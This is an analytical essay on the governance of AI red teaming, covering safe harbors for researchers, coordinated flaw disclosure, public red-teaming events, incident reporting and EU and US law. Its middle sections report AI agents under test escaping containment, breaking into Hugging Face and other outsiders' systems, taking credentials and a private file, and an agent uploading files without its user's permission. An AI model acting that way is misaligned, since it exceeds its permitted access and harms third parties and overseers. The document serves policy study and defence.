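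A developer's obligations to these people must come from what it can do to them. It can ban or sue the researcher, expose the letter-writers to risks that nobody asked them about, and damage the other company's business.

### What independent researchers risk

An artist tested the image generator Midjourney and concluded that it had a "visual plagiarism problem". *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) describes how Midjourney then suspended the artist's account several times without warning or explanation. Suspensions without refunds soon cost a researcher hundreds of dollars, and a new account is hard to open when the company also bans the researcher's credit card and email address. Midjourney wrote in its terms that if users knowingly infringed someone's intellectual property and this cost the company money, "we're going to come find You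 and collect that money from You".

The artist, Reid Southen, co-wrote the paper, so this isn't a neutral account. Longpre and colleagues also know of suspensions by OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection, but they withhold most of the details to keep the researchers anonymous, so outsiders can't check whether the companies had good reasons. They also say that OpenAI is often lax about enforcing its rules.

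Researchers also worry about lawsuits, mainly under two American laws. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets a company sue someone who uses its computers without authorisation or beyond the access they have. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act lets it sue someone who gets around the technical locks on copyrighted material. It is unclear how either law applies to a person who types a clever prompt into a chatbot. But when the New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI tried to get the case dismissed partly by alleging that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking.

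The US Department of Justice announced in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. But the policy doesn't stop a company from suing, and because it covers research into security flaws, it may not protect someone who checks whether a chatbot produces hate speech.

Longpre and colleagues describe several ways these risks distort research. Some researchers wait to see what happens to the first person who tries something. Others choose milder subjects, or show their findings only to friends. Many work on Meta's Llama models, which they can download and attack on their own computers without risking the loss of an account. These observations come from informal conversations among people who chose to do safety research anyway. They leave out anyone the risks deterred entirely, so they probably understate the problem.

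### Two promises and their conditions

The proposed remedy is a safe harbor with legal and technical parts. In the legal part, the developer promises not to sue anyone who researches its systems in good faith and follows its published rules. It treats the research as authorised, waives the terms of service that forbid it, and, if somebody else sues the researcher, says publicly that the researcher acted in good faith. In the technical part, the developer promises to make reasonable efforts not to penalise the researcher's account, to hear appeals, and to restore any account it suspended by mistake.

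In return, researchers agree to test only the systems that the rules cover, report flaws promptly, and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. They also agree to avoid damaging systems or disturbing other users. If a flaw exposes someone else's data, they must stop testing, report it immediately and delete their copies.

A researcher's protection depends largely on who decides whether the researcher acted in good faith. In 2024, Meta and Anthropic both reserved "final and sole discretion" over that question, so either company could withdraw its protection from a researcher whose findings embarrassed it. Longpre and colleagues think the most important condition of a legal safe harbor is that the company not be the only judge of good faith.

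A company also can't protect anyone from criminal law. In some countries, using an image generator to produce certain pictures is a crime whatever the reason, so only a government can protect a researcher who tests whether a generator will make them.

Developers worry that criminals will pose as researchers. Legal protection for researchers gives these criminals little help, because a court can examine afterwards what they did, and anyone who stole data or sold a jailbreak will have broken the rules. Protecting researchers' accounts from bans is riskier. Suppose a dangerous request gets past a model's safeguards 1% of the time. If the developer bans an account after five such requests, a criminal has about a 5% chance of getting at least one through. A criminal who passes as a researcher and makes 500 requests has a chance above 99%.

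Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities, non-profits or a government body could approve researchers in advance and give them traceable access keys. Each organisation would be responsible for misuse of its keys. The University of Michigan has played a similar role for researchers who want Meta's social media data. Outside approval would shift the work of checking researchers away from developers, but if a developer picks only a few friendly partners, its critics still won't get access. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and report a strong impression among researchers that knowing someone at OpenAI already helps.

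The other answer is to let anyone test and to provide a fair way to appeal a mistaken suspension. Appeals seem good enough for studies of bias or plagiarism, where 500 extra attempts endanger nobody. Studies of biological weapons or hacking need the advance check. A developer can keep its filters on under either arrangement, since researchers are usually trying to find out whether the filters work.

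### What companies have offered

A bug bounty pays researchers for reporting the kinds of flaws a company has listed, while a safe harbor protects them from being penalized for looking. In March 2024, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta each had at least one of the two, while Midjourney and Inflection had neither. The safe harbors mostly covered traditional security flaws, such as getting into another person's account. They didn't cover jailbreaks or hateful output, which many AI researchers study.

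OpenAI extended its safe harbor to academic research on model safety after reading a draft of the paper, though the authors found the new scope somewhat unclear. A year later, Sinha and colleagues found that leading developers' usage policies often still gave good-faith security researchers no protection. Anthropic's usage policy bans jailbreaking without prior authorisation, so researchers need the company's permission to look for flaws this way. Contests such as Gray Swan's let outsiders attack models, but the organisers choose the targets and dates.

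Researchers don't always meet their obligations either. According to Sinha and colleagues, they often skip the usual steps for responsible disclosure, or study attacks that no real attacker would bother with. Sinha and colleagues describe a scheme in which testers stay within the agreed limits and report through the agreed channel, while the company grants reasonable legal protection, allows publication after a grace period, and keeps the testers informed about the fix. The scheme is meant for red teams working with a host, but most of it easily applies to people who test without an invitation.

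### When one flaw affects several companies

Researchers found a way to make a language model reveal parts of its training data. They told OpenAI, which fixed the flaw, but Google later released models with the same weakness. Sinha and colleagues think better coordination might have prevented this.

A researcher who finds a hidden instruction that fools three companies' email assistants currently has to find a contact at each company and negotiate a deadline with each one. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre and colleagues, proposes a standard form for reporting AI flaws, disclosure programmes that legally protect the people who use them, and a shared system for sending each report to every company the flaw may affect. Sinha and colleagues agree that companies should coordinate but would build on the institutions that already handle software flaws, because separate institutions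 for AI would split the work.

Wider reporting increases the chance of a leak. If ten developers receive a working attack and each has a 2% chance of leaking it before the flaw is fixed, there is an 18% chance that at least one will. But developers of similar products still need to know that theirs may be vulnerable. The first warning could describe the type of attack, and the working example could go only to companies that confirm they are affected.

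The usual 90 days of confidentiality also assumes that someone can fix the flaw in that time. Engineers can often fix ordinary software with a small code change, but nobody knows a general fix for prompt injection. Sinha and colleagues recommend treating prompt injection as a class of weakness and each working attack as a separate flaw. A researcher could then report a particular email that fools an assistant and publish it once the developer has blocked it, without waiting for a fix for the whole class. Sinha and colleagues expect some flaws to require longer deadlines and consultation with more parties, especially when people have already downloaded the model.

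### Who chooses the harms?

Independent researchers decide what to look for, but most people whom a product might harm never get that choice, because the developer lists the harms that its red team tests for. Public red-teaming events are supposed to correct this by letting ordinary people attack the models.

The non-profit Humane Intelligence worked with NIST on one such event in September and October 2024. Any US resident aged 18 or over could sign up, and 457 people did. They attacked three language models in three roles, trying to get a meal planner to give harmful food advice, a travel adviser to make factual errors or nonsensical plans, and a film and television guide to reveal spoilers. The goal was to produce as many failures as possible.

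The organisers then invited some of the 30 highest scorers to a cybersecurity conference that October. There, two teams attacked office software submitted by four companies, looking for failures in six categories of risk taken from a NIST framework. The teams also had to say how useful the categories were. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes both events and a third, which Humane Intelligence held with the Singaporean government across nine countries and languages.

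Kennedy and colleagues consider the events a success and a model for other countries, but several of them work for Humane Intelligence. They report no change to any product that the participants tested. The closest to a practical result was in Singapore, where the event produced data for new benchmarks and identified areas for further work that the government is now pursuing.

The design of the American events also weakens the claim that the public set the agenda. NIST defined the three scenarios, so the 457 participants chose how to attack but not which harms to look for. Few of them would probably have chosen film spoilers. Scoring people by the number of failures they find also encourages them to look for easy ones, a problem that Feffer and colleagues found in other exercises where people were short of time. The organisers then took the highest scorers to the second event, which selected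 for skill at attacking models, and that skill has little to do with being at risk from them.

Still, the argument for letting affected people choose is a good one. Kennedy and colleagues point out that in-house testing favours the developer's categories over the ones its users would name, and that general lists of harms fit local norms badly. The developer of the voice model that criminals could use for scam calls, for example, might list "fraud", check that the model refuses to impersonate a bank, and stop there. Older people who receive these calls might be far more afraid of a voice that sounds like a grandchild in trouble.

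Such consultation has limits. People outside the field can't be expected to know which steps in making a pathogen are dangerous, and a simple vote would tend to neglect harms that fall on small groups. Volunteers also tend to be people interested in technology. The first American event invited AI researchers, security professionals and lawyers, among others.

A developer could avoid most of these problems by asking affected groups to nominate harms and leaving its specialists to design the tests. It would then publish the list of nominated harms and explain any decision not to test one. This would cost little compared with a six-week red-teaming operation, and it would give people who will never buy the product some way to tell whether the company listened to them.

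### A test that reached other companies

Red teaming is, by definition, done with permission. In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well its models could hack with their usual safeguards reduced. It had permission to attack its own systems, but its agents also got into the systems of Hugging Face, which hadn't given permission. The agents were intruders there, regardless of what OpenAI had intended.

OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August. The timeline below combines that report with Metz and Stone's account in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*.

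| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 26 | Models under test reach the open internet, and a team at OpenAI notices |
| July 11–13 | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing who was behind it |
| July 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected |
| July 19 | OpenAI's security monitoring raises an alert about other activity by its agents |
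| July 20 | OpenAI finds signs that its agents attacked Hugging Face, and the two companies compare evidence |
| July 21 | OpenAI announces its part in the incident |
| July 25 | OpenAI stops all training and use of the research model mainly responsible |

Hugging Face found the intrusion, dealt with it and told the public before OpenAI suspected that its own agents were involved. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that the intruder had reached some internal datasets and several credentials. The company was still checking whether the attack had affected customers' data and promised to contact anyone affected. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks*, it had to use a Chinese open-weight model for its investigation because the safeguards on proprietary models blocked its requests.

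The agents affected other outsiders too. They used an account belonging to a customer of a company OpenAI doesn't name, and a computing environment rented by a customer of Modal, a cloud provider. OpenAI found no evidence of harm to the unnamed company's own data or systems, and Modal confirmed that nobody had compromised its platform. The agents also downloaded a private file from a Hugging Face user's account.

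In response, OpenAI blocked the evaluation from running, initially cut off outbound network access from the affected research environment, and rebuilt systems that the agents had compromised. It told the software company JFrog about flaws that the agents had exploited in one of JFrog's products, and helped check the fixes. In an update to its July statement, OpenAI also announced that it was working with METR and Redwood Research, two groups that study AI risk, on an outside assessment of how the models had behaved (OpenAI, 2026).

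Anthropic had a similar problem. In July it said its models had hacked into three organisations during testing, according to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) adds that the company had misconfigured the evaluations, which dated back to April. Up to three months may therefore have passed between the first breach and the public disclosure, though Anthropic may have told the victims sooner. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic says it halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

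### Containment comes before notice

Before a victim can learn from the developer who attacked it, the developer has to discover what its models did and then tell the victim. OpenAI's discovery began with an alert about something else and came seven days after the break-in ended. OpenAI told the victim that same day. A strict deadline for notice would have made no difference here if it were counted only from the discovery.

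Better containment and monitoring would have helped. OpenAI concedes that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response", and the clearest was in May. Metz and Stone write that the models also began to find Hugging Face credentials around that time, although OpenAI believes this was unrelated to the later attack. It isn't clear whether the team that noticed the internet access knew about the credentials. If the team did, a short message in May would have let Hugging Face replace them.

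OpenAI says that its test environment had several layers of protection, and that the agents got through partly by exploiting flaws nobody knew about. That is a fair excuse for the first escape, but it doesn't explain why testing could continue for weeks after a team had seen models reach the internet from an environment built to prevent it. A developer that tests hacking ability with the safeguards off should decide in advance which events will automatically stop the test, including any unexpected connection to the outside world.

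Developers already ask researchers to meet a similar standard. A researcher who comes across other people's data has to stop, report it and delete the copies. Someone who broke into OpenAI's servers and kept going for three days would have trouble claiming good faith. OpenAI's agents did that to Hugging Face without anyone at OpenAI knowing. Intent matters when a court decides on a punishment, but it doesn't change how much work Hugging Face had to do afterwards.

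Notice also has to be useful to its recipient. Hugging Face has its own users to warn, and it can only tell them what the agents took if OpenAI supplies the details. Such details also let the two companies see, when they compared records on July 20, that Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials the agents had taken. Other people affected, such as the user whose private file the agents downloaded, must also be told, and the companies should agree on who will tell them.

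A developer should compensate the victim for its losses as well as repair its own systems. Hugging Face had to investigate, replace credentials and answer questions from worried customers because of a test that was meant to benefit OpenAI. This is the simplest form of the external cost in the voice model example, since Hugging Face bore the expense of a test whose results went to OpenAI. Paying for such losses gives a developer a financial reason to contain the next test properly. OpenAI's repairs with JFrog went beyond what it owed Hugging Face, since they protect other companies that use the same software.

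Responsibility is harder to assign when a contractor runs the test. The developer supplies a powerful model, perhaps without its usual safeguards, and the contractor runs the computers that are supposed to contain it. If the model escapes, the victim's logs will show traffic from the contractor, which may know little about what the model can do. Each company might reasonably assume that the other will notify the victim. Sinha and colleagues recommend that the host and the red team agree before testing on who handles disclosure, and the same rule would work for a developer and its contractor.

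The contract should name one company to give notice and specify who can stop the test at any hour. If that company is the contractor and it fails to act, the developer should still have to step in, because the developer chose the contractor, supplied the model, and can usually refuse to let the model run. A victim can't be expected to work out from a private contract which company to pursue.

### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

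On August 4, 2026, two weeks after OpenAI's announcement, the Open Secure AI Alliance published a draft system for reporting such incidents, the Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE (Linux Foundation, *Proposing the SAFE Working Group*, 2026). Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat helped write the draft.

Members would have to report an incident if an AI system got into someone else's system without authorisation, exposed confidential information, or kept probing a real target after its operator suspected it had no permission. They would also report some near misses. According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), the draft states that "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable", and a developer that believed its model was in a simulation would still have to report what it did.

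Axios and Cybersecurity Dive reported the proposed deadlines. The last column applies them to the Hugging Face case as if SAFE had existed and the deadlines had run from July 20, when OpenAI found the connection.

| Step | Draft deadline | Date for OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Tell affected organisations | As soon as possible | July 20 (OpenAI did) |
| Tell customers about a credible exposure of their data | 72 hours | July 23 |
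| Send SAFE a confidential first report | Four business days | July 24 |
| Publish a preliminary account, where appropriate | 30 days | August 19 |
| Report on repairs | 90 days | October 18 |

OpenAI would have had little difficulty meeting most of these requirements. Its full technical report came out on August 26, a week after the 30-day mark, but its statement of July 21 might have counted as a preliminary account. The rule on near misses could have mattered more. If it had covered the incident on May 26, when the models first reached the internet, SAFE would have had a report by June 1, almost six weeks before the attack, though this would have helped only if someone at SAFE had read the report and seen the danger.

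SAFE's main purpose is to learn from incidents. Members would keep the evidence, including the instructions the agent received, the tools it used and the permissions it had. SAFE would look for failures that recur across companies, recommend protections against them, and perhaps publish tests and detection rules that anyone could use. Government agencies could be "non-controlling observers". The exchange would hold detailed accounts of how to get into many companies, so it would need excellent security.

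Nvidia's Justin Boitano told Axios that SAFE is modeled on NASA's voluntary, confidential system for reporting aviation incidents. But the American aviation regulator usually waives penalties for pilots who promptly report their own accidental violations, while SAFE has no formal safe harbor for companies that report themselves. A company's lawyers may well advise it to say as little as possible, for the same reasons that researchers keep quiet about jailbreaks. The alliance is relying on security professionals' habit of sharing information, and an Nvidia executive says there has been "very little pushback".

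Companies that dislike the idea can stay out, however. Microsoft belongs to the alliance, but OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta don't, according to Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026). Hugging Face helped to write the rules, but the company whose agents attacked it hasn't joined. When a reporter asked about OpenAI's absence, Nvidia's Mark Weatherford replied that several large companies hadn't signed up and that the Linux Foundation still had hundreds of applicants to vet. He didn't say whether OpenAI had applied.

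Weatherford also said that Nvidia wanted to "get in front of" the debate in Washington about new laws, which suggests that the alliance hopes to influence regulation as well as improve security. That doesn't make SAFE a bad proposal, since the telecom companies that helped Britain write its security rules also had their own interests.

In early September, the proposal was still open for comments on the Open Secure AI Alliance's page *AI security has to be built in the open*. When Weatherford defended the alliance in October, he spoke about its membership and didn't announce that anyone had adopted the guidelines.

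Several major developers accept at least part of a duty to inform outsiders. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) calls for "timely notification of actionable information to the right sets of actors", and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all belong to the Forum. In September, OpenAI introduced a framework for investigating and disclosing cases in which its models misbehave, and published six cases. In one, an agent uploaded files to the internet without asking its user. OpenAI still decides which cases count and when to disclose them. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told CBS News that the framework was a step in the right direction but that the process "remains internal and voluntary".

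## Which of these duties are law?

The European Union requires developers of the most capable models to attack their own models and record what they find. California requires large developers to publish how they deal with catastrophic risks, and New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, but none of the three specifies which tests to run. Customers who build on a model have a legal right to some information about it in the European Union, and to much less in the three states. No statute or pledge discussed here requires a developer to publish or share its security tools.

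The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models, which have many possible uses, since August 2025. Article 53 sets documentation duties. Article 55 adds testing and other duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning those capable enough to harm health, safety, fundamental rights or society on a large scale. The Act presumes that a model is this capable if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. A developer that sells only finished products is still covered, because under the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), building a model into a product for sale counts as putting the model on the market.

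The first of the state laws is the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a broader bill in 2024, and an analysis for the California State Assembly called SB 53 "very light-touch". In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in December 2025 but complained that it lacked "adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026) then rewrote the act to resemble California's law, and Hochul signed the new version on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed with the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB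 315.

| Law | Who must comply | What they must do | Who sees the results | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of models with systemic risk | Attack the model, document the tests, reduce the risks, report serious incidents | The EU's AI Office; national authorities for some incidents | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| AI Act, Article 53 | Developers of general-purpose models, with an exception for some open-source ones | Keep technical documentation and inform companies that build on the model | The AI Office and those companies | The same |
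| California SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report with each new model, report critical incidents within 15 days | The public sees the framework and summaries; the state sees incident reports | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same | The same, but with 72 hours to report incidents | The same | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
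| Illinois SB 315 | The same | As in New York, with the framework and a yearly outside audit from January 2028 | As in California, and the public sees a redacted audit report | As in New York |

### The duty to test

Article 55 is the only one of these provisions that directly requires red teaming. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, developers must use "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", and the work must include "conducting and documenting adversarial testing of the model". The article doesn't specify how many attacks to run, how long to spend on them or who should carry them out. Sending a model 300 copies of one malicious email would count as some adversarial testing, but it wouldn't reflect the state of the art.

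The EU leaves much of the detail to a voluntary code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Meta announced in July 2025 that it wouldn't sign. *Article 55* still requires a developer that follows neither the code nor an official European standard to show the Commission some other adequate way of complying.

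For the first year, the European Commission had no power to enforce these rules. It says its AI Office spent that time receiving information from developers and holding technical talks with them. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) reports that since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, get access to a model to evaluate it, order a developer to reduce a risk, and impose fines. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* reports that the Commission can also restrict a model's sale and fine a company, wherever it is based, just for refusing to answer a request for information.

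The AI Office's right of access may turn out to matter more than the fines, because the Office doesn't need a developer's invitation. Gray Swan's contestants, the government institutes and OpenAI's outside testers all attacked models at a developer's invitation. According to Lawfare, the Office can also commission independent evaluations that include access to source code, so a developer can no longer be sure that it alone will test its model with that access.

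The three state laws require a large developer to publish a framework that describes how it looks for dangerous capabilities, applies safeguards and uses outside assessors, and then to follow that framework. None of the laws contains the words "red teaming" or "adversarial testing", but they make the testing commitments in a developer's framework legally binding. If the framework says that an outside team will attack every new model for six weeks, and the developer skips this, the state's attorney general can sue.

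But the developer writes the framework, and a cautious lawyer will prefer "We use outside experts where appropriate" to a promise of six weeks, because the vaguer wording is almost impossible to violate. New York's law leaves a little less room for vague promises than California's. It asks a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject, while California's asks the developer to describe how it "approaches" each one.

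The frameworks also need to cover only catastrophic risks. California defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaping its developer's or user's control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision. New York and Illinois copied this definition almost word for word.

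The travel agency's email assistant could expose every inbox in the company without coming close to that threshold. An automated scam caller might qualify, because the list of crimes includes theft by false pretense, but at $1,000 per victim it would have to cheat more than a million people, and a court would have to treat all the calls as one incident. The chatbot that gives dangerous advice to a grieving user falls outside the definition. The EU's idea of systemic risk is broader and might include a prompt injection weakness that thousands of products inherit from one model.

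### An audit from 2028

Of the three states, only Illinois requires an independent audit, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out. From January 2028, a large developer must hire an outside auditor every year. Neither company may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor may read unredacted documents, but the developer can require the auditor to do so on its premises and can restrict note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

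The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the law and examines its internal controls. The Illinois law does not require the auditor to test the model with hostile prompts. A developer could pass by faithfully following a weak framework. The audit is more useful against the problem that Majumdar and colleagues describe, in which a company runs a test and then loses track of the findings. An auditor can ask for records of the findings if the developer promised in its framework to keep them.

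The ban on financial interests also leaves auditors with a reason to be lenient if they want to be rehired, because the developer chooses its auditor each year. Illinois could have avoided this by having the state pick the auditor and charge the developer. The auditor must still sign a published report describing its methods and any conflicts of interest, which critics can check.

### The duty to document and report

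SB 53 requires a frontier developer, the laws' term for one whose models pass the computing threshold, to publish a short report when it releases a new model. The report gives the release date, intended uses, supported languages and similar facts. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and how much outsiders took part. A system card that contains this information satisfies the rule. The report must come out no later than the model, so Google probably could not release a model today as it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose card came out weeks after the product.

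The law also bars developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk, unless they made it in good faith and with good reason. This should discourage a company from hiding a bad result on biological weapons. The rule doesn't cover claims about ordinary security, such as Google's "our most secure model yet". Developers may black out material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, though they must describe what they removed and keep the full version for five years.

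Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state, but the definition is narrow. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk, as well as theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model if either leads to death or injury. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke such deception.

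The break-in at Hugging Face shows how narrow the reporting duty is. OpenAI's agents entered another company's systems and took credentials, but nobody is known to have been hurt, and no one has put the damage anywhere near $1 billion. Only the clause on deception might apply. The exception for tests may not protect OpenAI, because it designed its test to measure hacking, not deception. Someone would still have to show that the agents deceived OpenAI and that catastrophic risk rose as a result. If the clause did apply, the deadline would have been August 4 in California, 15 days after OpenAI found the connection, and July 23 under the 72-hour rule in New York and Illinois. OpenAI announced its part publicly on July 21, before either date. The voluntary SAFE draft would have covered the break-in, because unauthorised access alone is enough.

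Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities (activeMind.legal, *Article 55*). It doesn't set a deadline in days.

In California, officials may pass developers' incident reports to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government, and the public can't request copies. New York and Illinois have similar rules. None of these laws provides for warning another developer whose model may have the same weakness. Other companies will get only a yearly report in which the state combines the incidents and removes the names, and California's first one is due in 2027. A second company could still release a model with a flaw that the first has already repaired.

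Members of the public, including independent researchers, can also report an incident to California's emergency office. The office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's. The law doesn't protect outside researchers from being banned or sued for finding the problem.

Employees get more protection. In California and Illinois, a developer may not punish an employee responsible for assessing critical safety risks for telling the authorities about a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe or a breach of the law. This should cover many in-house red teamers, but probably not the outside contractors who are taking on some of the work, because both laws refer to employees. Illinois's law and California's SB 53 both require an anonymous reporting channel, with monthly updates for the employee and quarterly updates for directors, although Davis Wright Tremaine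 presents Illinois's channel as an advance on California. New York's law doesn't protect whistleblowers.

### The duty to inform customers

Article 53 comes closest to giving the travel agency a right to information. A developer must keep technical documentation for the authorities and give a second set to "downstream providers", the companies that build its model into their own AI systems. Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) shows which annex of the Act covers each set and notes an exception for free open-source models. The exception doesn't apply to models with systemic risk.

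For models with systemic risk, the authorities' set must include a detailed description of any red teaming, whether by staff or outsiders. The customers' set must help them understand what the model can and can't do. It includes the model's intended tasks, its use policy and the formats it accepts, among other things, but has no entry for red teaming. A developer could perhaps satisfy Article 53 by telling the agency that the model "may follow instructions in untrusted content", without adding that it did so in 5% of tests.

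A firm that buys a finished assistant for its staff isn't a downstream provider and can't demand even this. The AI Act also has stricter rules for high-risk systems, including some used in hiring and medicine, but legislators have delayed them. They will now apply from December 2, 2027, or from August 2, 2028 for systems inside regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

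Under the three states' laws, customers get the same information as the public. The agency in Cardiff, for example, could learn from the list of supported languages whether a model is meant to work in Welsh, but not whether anyone tested it in Welsh. None of these laws requires a developer to warn customers about an unrepaired flaw or a change to its safeguards. Such warnings are left to contracts, most of which the developer writes.

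### What a fine is worth

Suppose a developer's framework promises a test for autonomous cyberattacks. The test and the delay it causes would cost $3 million and save the company an expected $2 million, so skipping it would gain the company $1 million. California's maximum penalty for one violation is $1 million, which would cancel that gain only if the developer were certain to be caught and to pay the maximum. In New York or Illinois, a repeat offender could pay $3 million, which would make the test worthwhile if the chance of being caught were above one in three.

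For a big company, the EU's fines are much larger than the American ones. If a company has a worldwide turnover of €20 billion, 3% is €600 million. The American penalties apply per violation, so they could add up, and bad publicity might cost a company more than any of them. But a penalty with a fixed ceiling matters less as a company grows, and the companies with the largest revenue tend to have the most capable models.

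Smaller developers may face no fine. Under SB 53, every developer above the computing threshold must publish the basic report and report incidents, but the penalties section covers only those with more than $500 million in revenue. New York and Illinois did the same. This spares start-ups from fines, although a well-funded one can train a dangerous model before it has many sales.

Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties. The New York and Illinois laws expressly state that they give private people no right to sue over violations. Wilson Sonsini notes that California's law has no such statement, and that employees there can sue a developer that retaliates against them. A customer or bystander who suffers a loss has to rely on other law.

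### Liability for a defective product

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, and treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person must normally prove that the product was defective, that harm occurred and that the defect caused it, but doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. People who didn't buy the product, including bystanders, can also bring a claim.

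A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how people could foreseeably use it and which security requirements apply to it. A manufacturer that still controls the software after the sale can also be liable for a defect that appears later, for instance because it failed to supply a necessary security update. A developer that runs a model on its own servers keeps this kind of control.

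The Directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the destruction of data. It excludes property used only for work, and any data used for work, even if the owner also uses that data privately. If a hidden instruction makes an assistant delete someone's family photographs, the owner may have a claim. The travel agency can't claim for lost bookings, because only individuals can claim. Someone who follows dangerous advice from a chatbot has a less certain claim, because the Directive's preamble says that information isn't a product, and a developer will argue that the advice was information.

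Skipping a customary test isn't a breach of the Directive, but it could weaken a developer's defence in court. A manufacturer can often defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This is very hard to prove if a test that competitors routinely run would have revealed the flaw. Suppose a developer never tested its email assistant against hidden instructions. PyRIT has been free to download since 2024, and Gray Swan has run public contests on this kind of attack, so the developer could hardly claim that nobody could have discovered the weakness.

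The Directive also lets a court order a manufacturer to hand over relevant evidence once the claimant has shown a plausible case. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The same presumption applies if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered. Whether the testing duty in Article 55 is such a requirement is an open question, and I expect claimants to raise it early.

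A developer can pass the customary tests and still be liable, because liability depends on whether the product is defective, and a defective product can pass 300 trials. Thorough red teaming therefore helps a developer mostly by finding flaws before they hurt anyone, and much less by providing a defense in court.

In American negligence cases, liability depends on whether a company was careless, so industry custom matters more directly, but it doesn't settle the question. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm that they could have avoided if they had carried working radios. Most tug owners didn't supply radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held the owner liable anyway, because a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. By that reasoning, skipping a common test is good evidence of carelessness, and a developer that skips an obvious test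 can't excuse itself by pointing out that its rivals skip it too.

### Orders and pledges that came and went

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 also required American companies building the most powerful models to give the federal government the results of their red team tests. It used the same threshold of 10^26 operations that the three states later adopted. The order was mainly about reporting and relied on the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

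In July 2023, a few months before Biden's order, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI voluntarily promised the White House that they would have staff and outside experts test their models before release. They also promised to share best practices and information about attempts to get around safeguards. There was no penalty for breaking these promises, and the companies chose how much to disclose about whether they kept them.

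The newest pledge is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump signed with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI on September 29, 2026. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) reports that the accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, though Trump called it "morally binding". Illinois will require a similar external auditor from 2028, and companies there can be fined for not having one.

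### The missing duty to share tools

Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers to use "protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", but a developer can comply by using software that it never shows to anyone else. The Commission may be able to examine that software during an evaluation, and the Act's confidentiality rules then apply to whatever it obtains. Illinois's auditors can see "all materials reasonably necessary" for their work. This might include the developer's attack software if the framework depends on it, but the developer can stop the auditors from taking a copy away.

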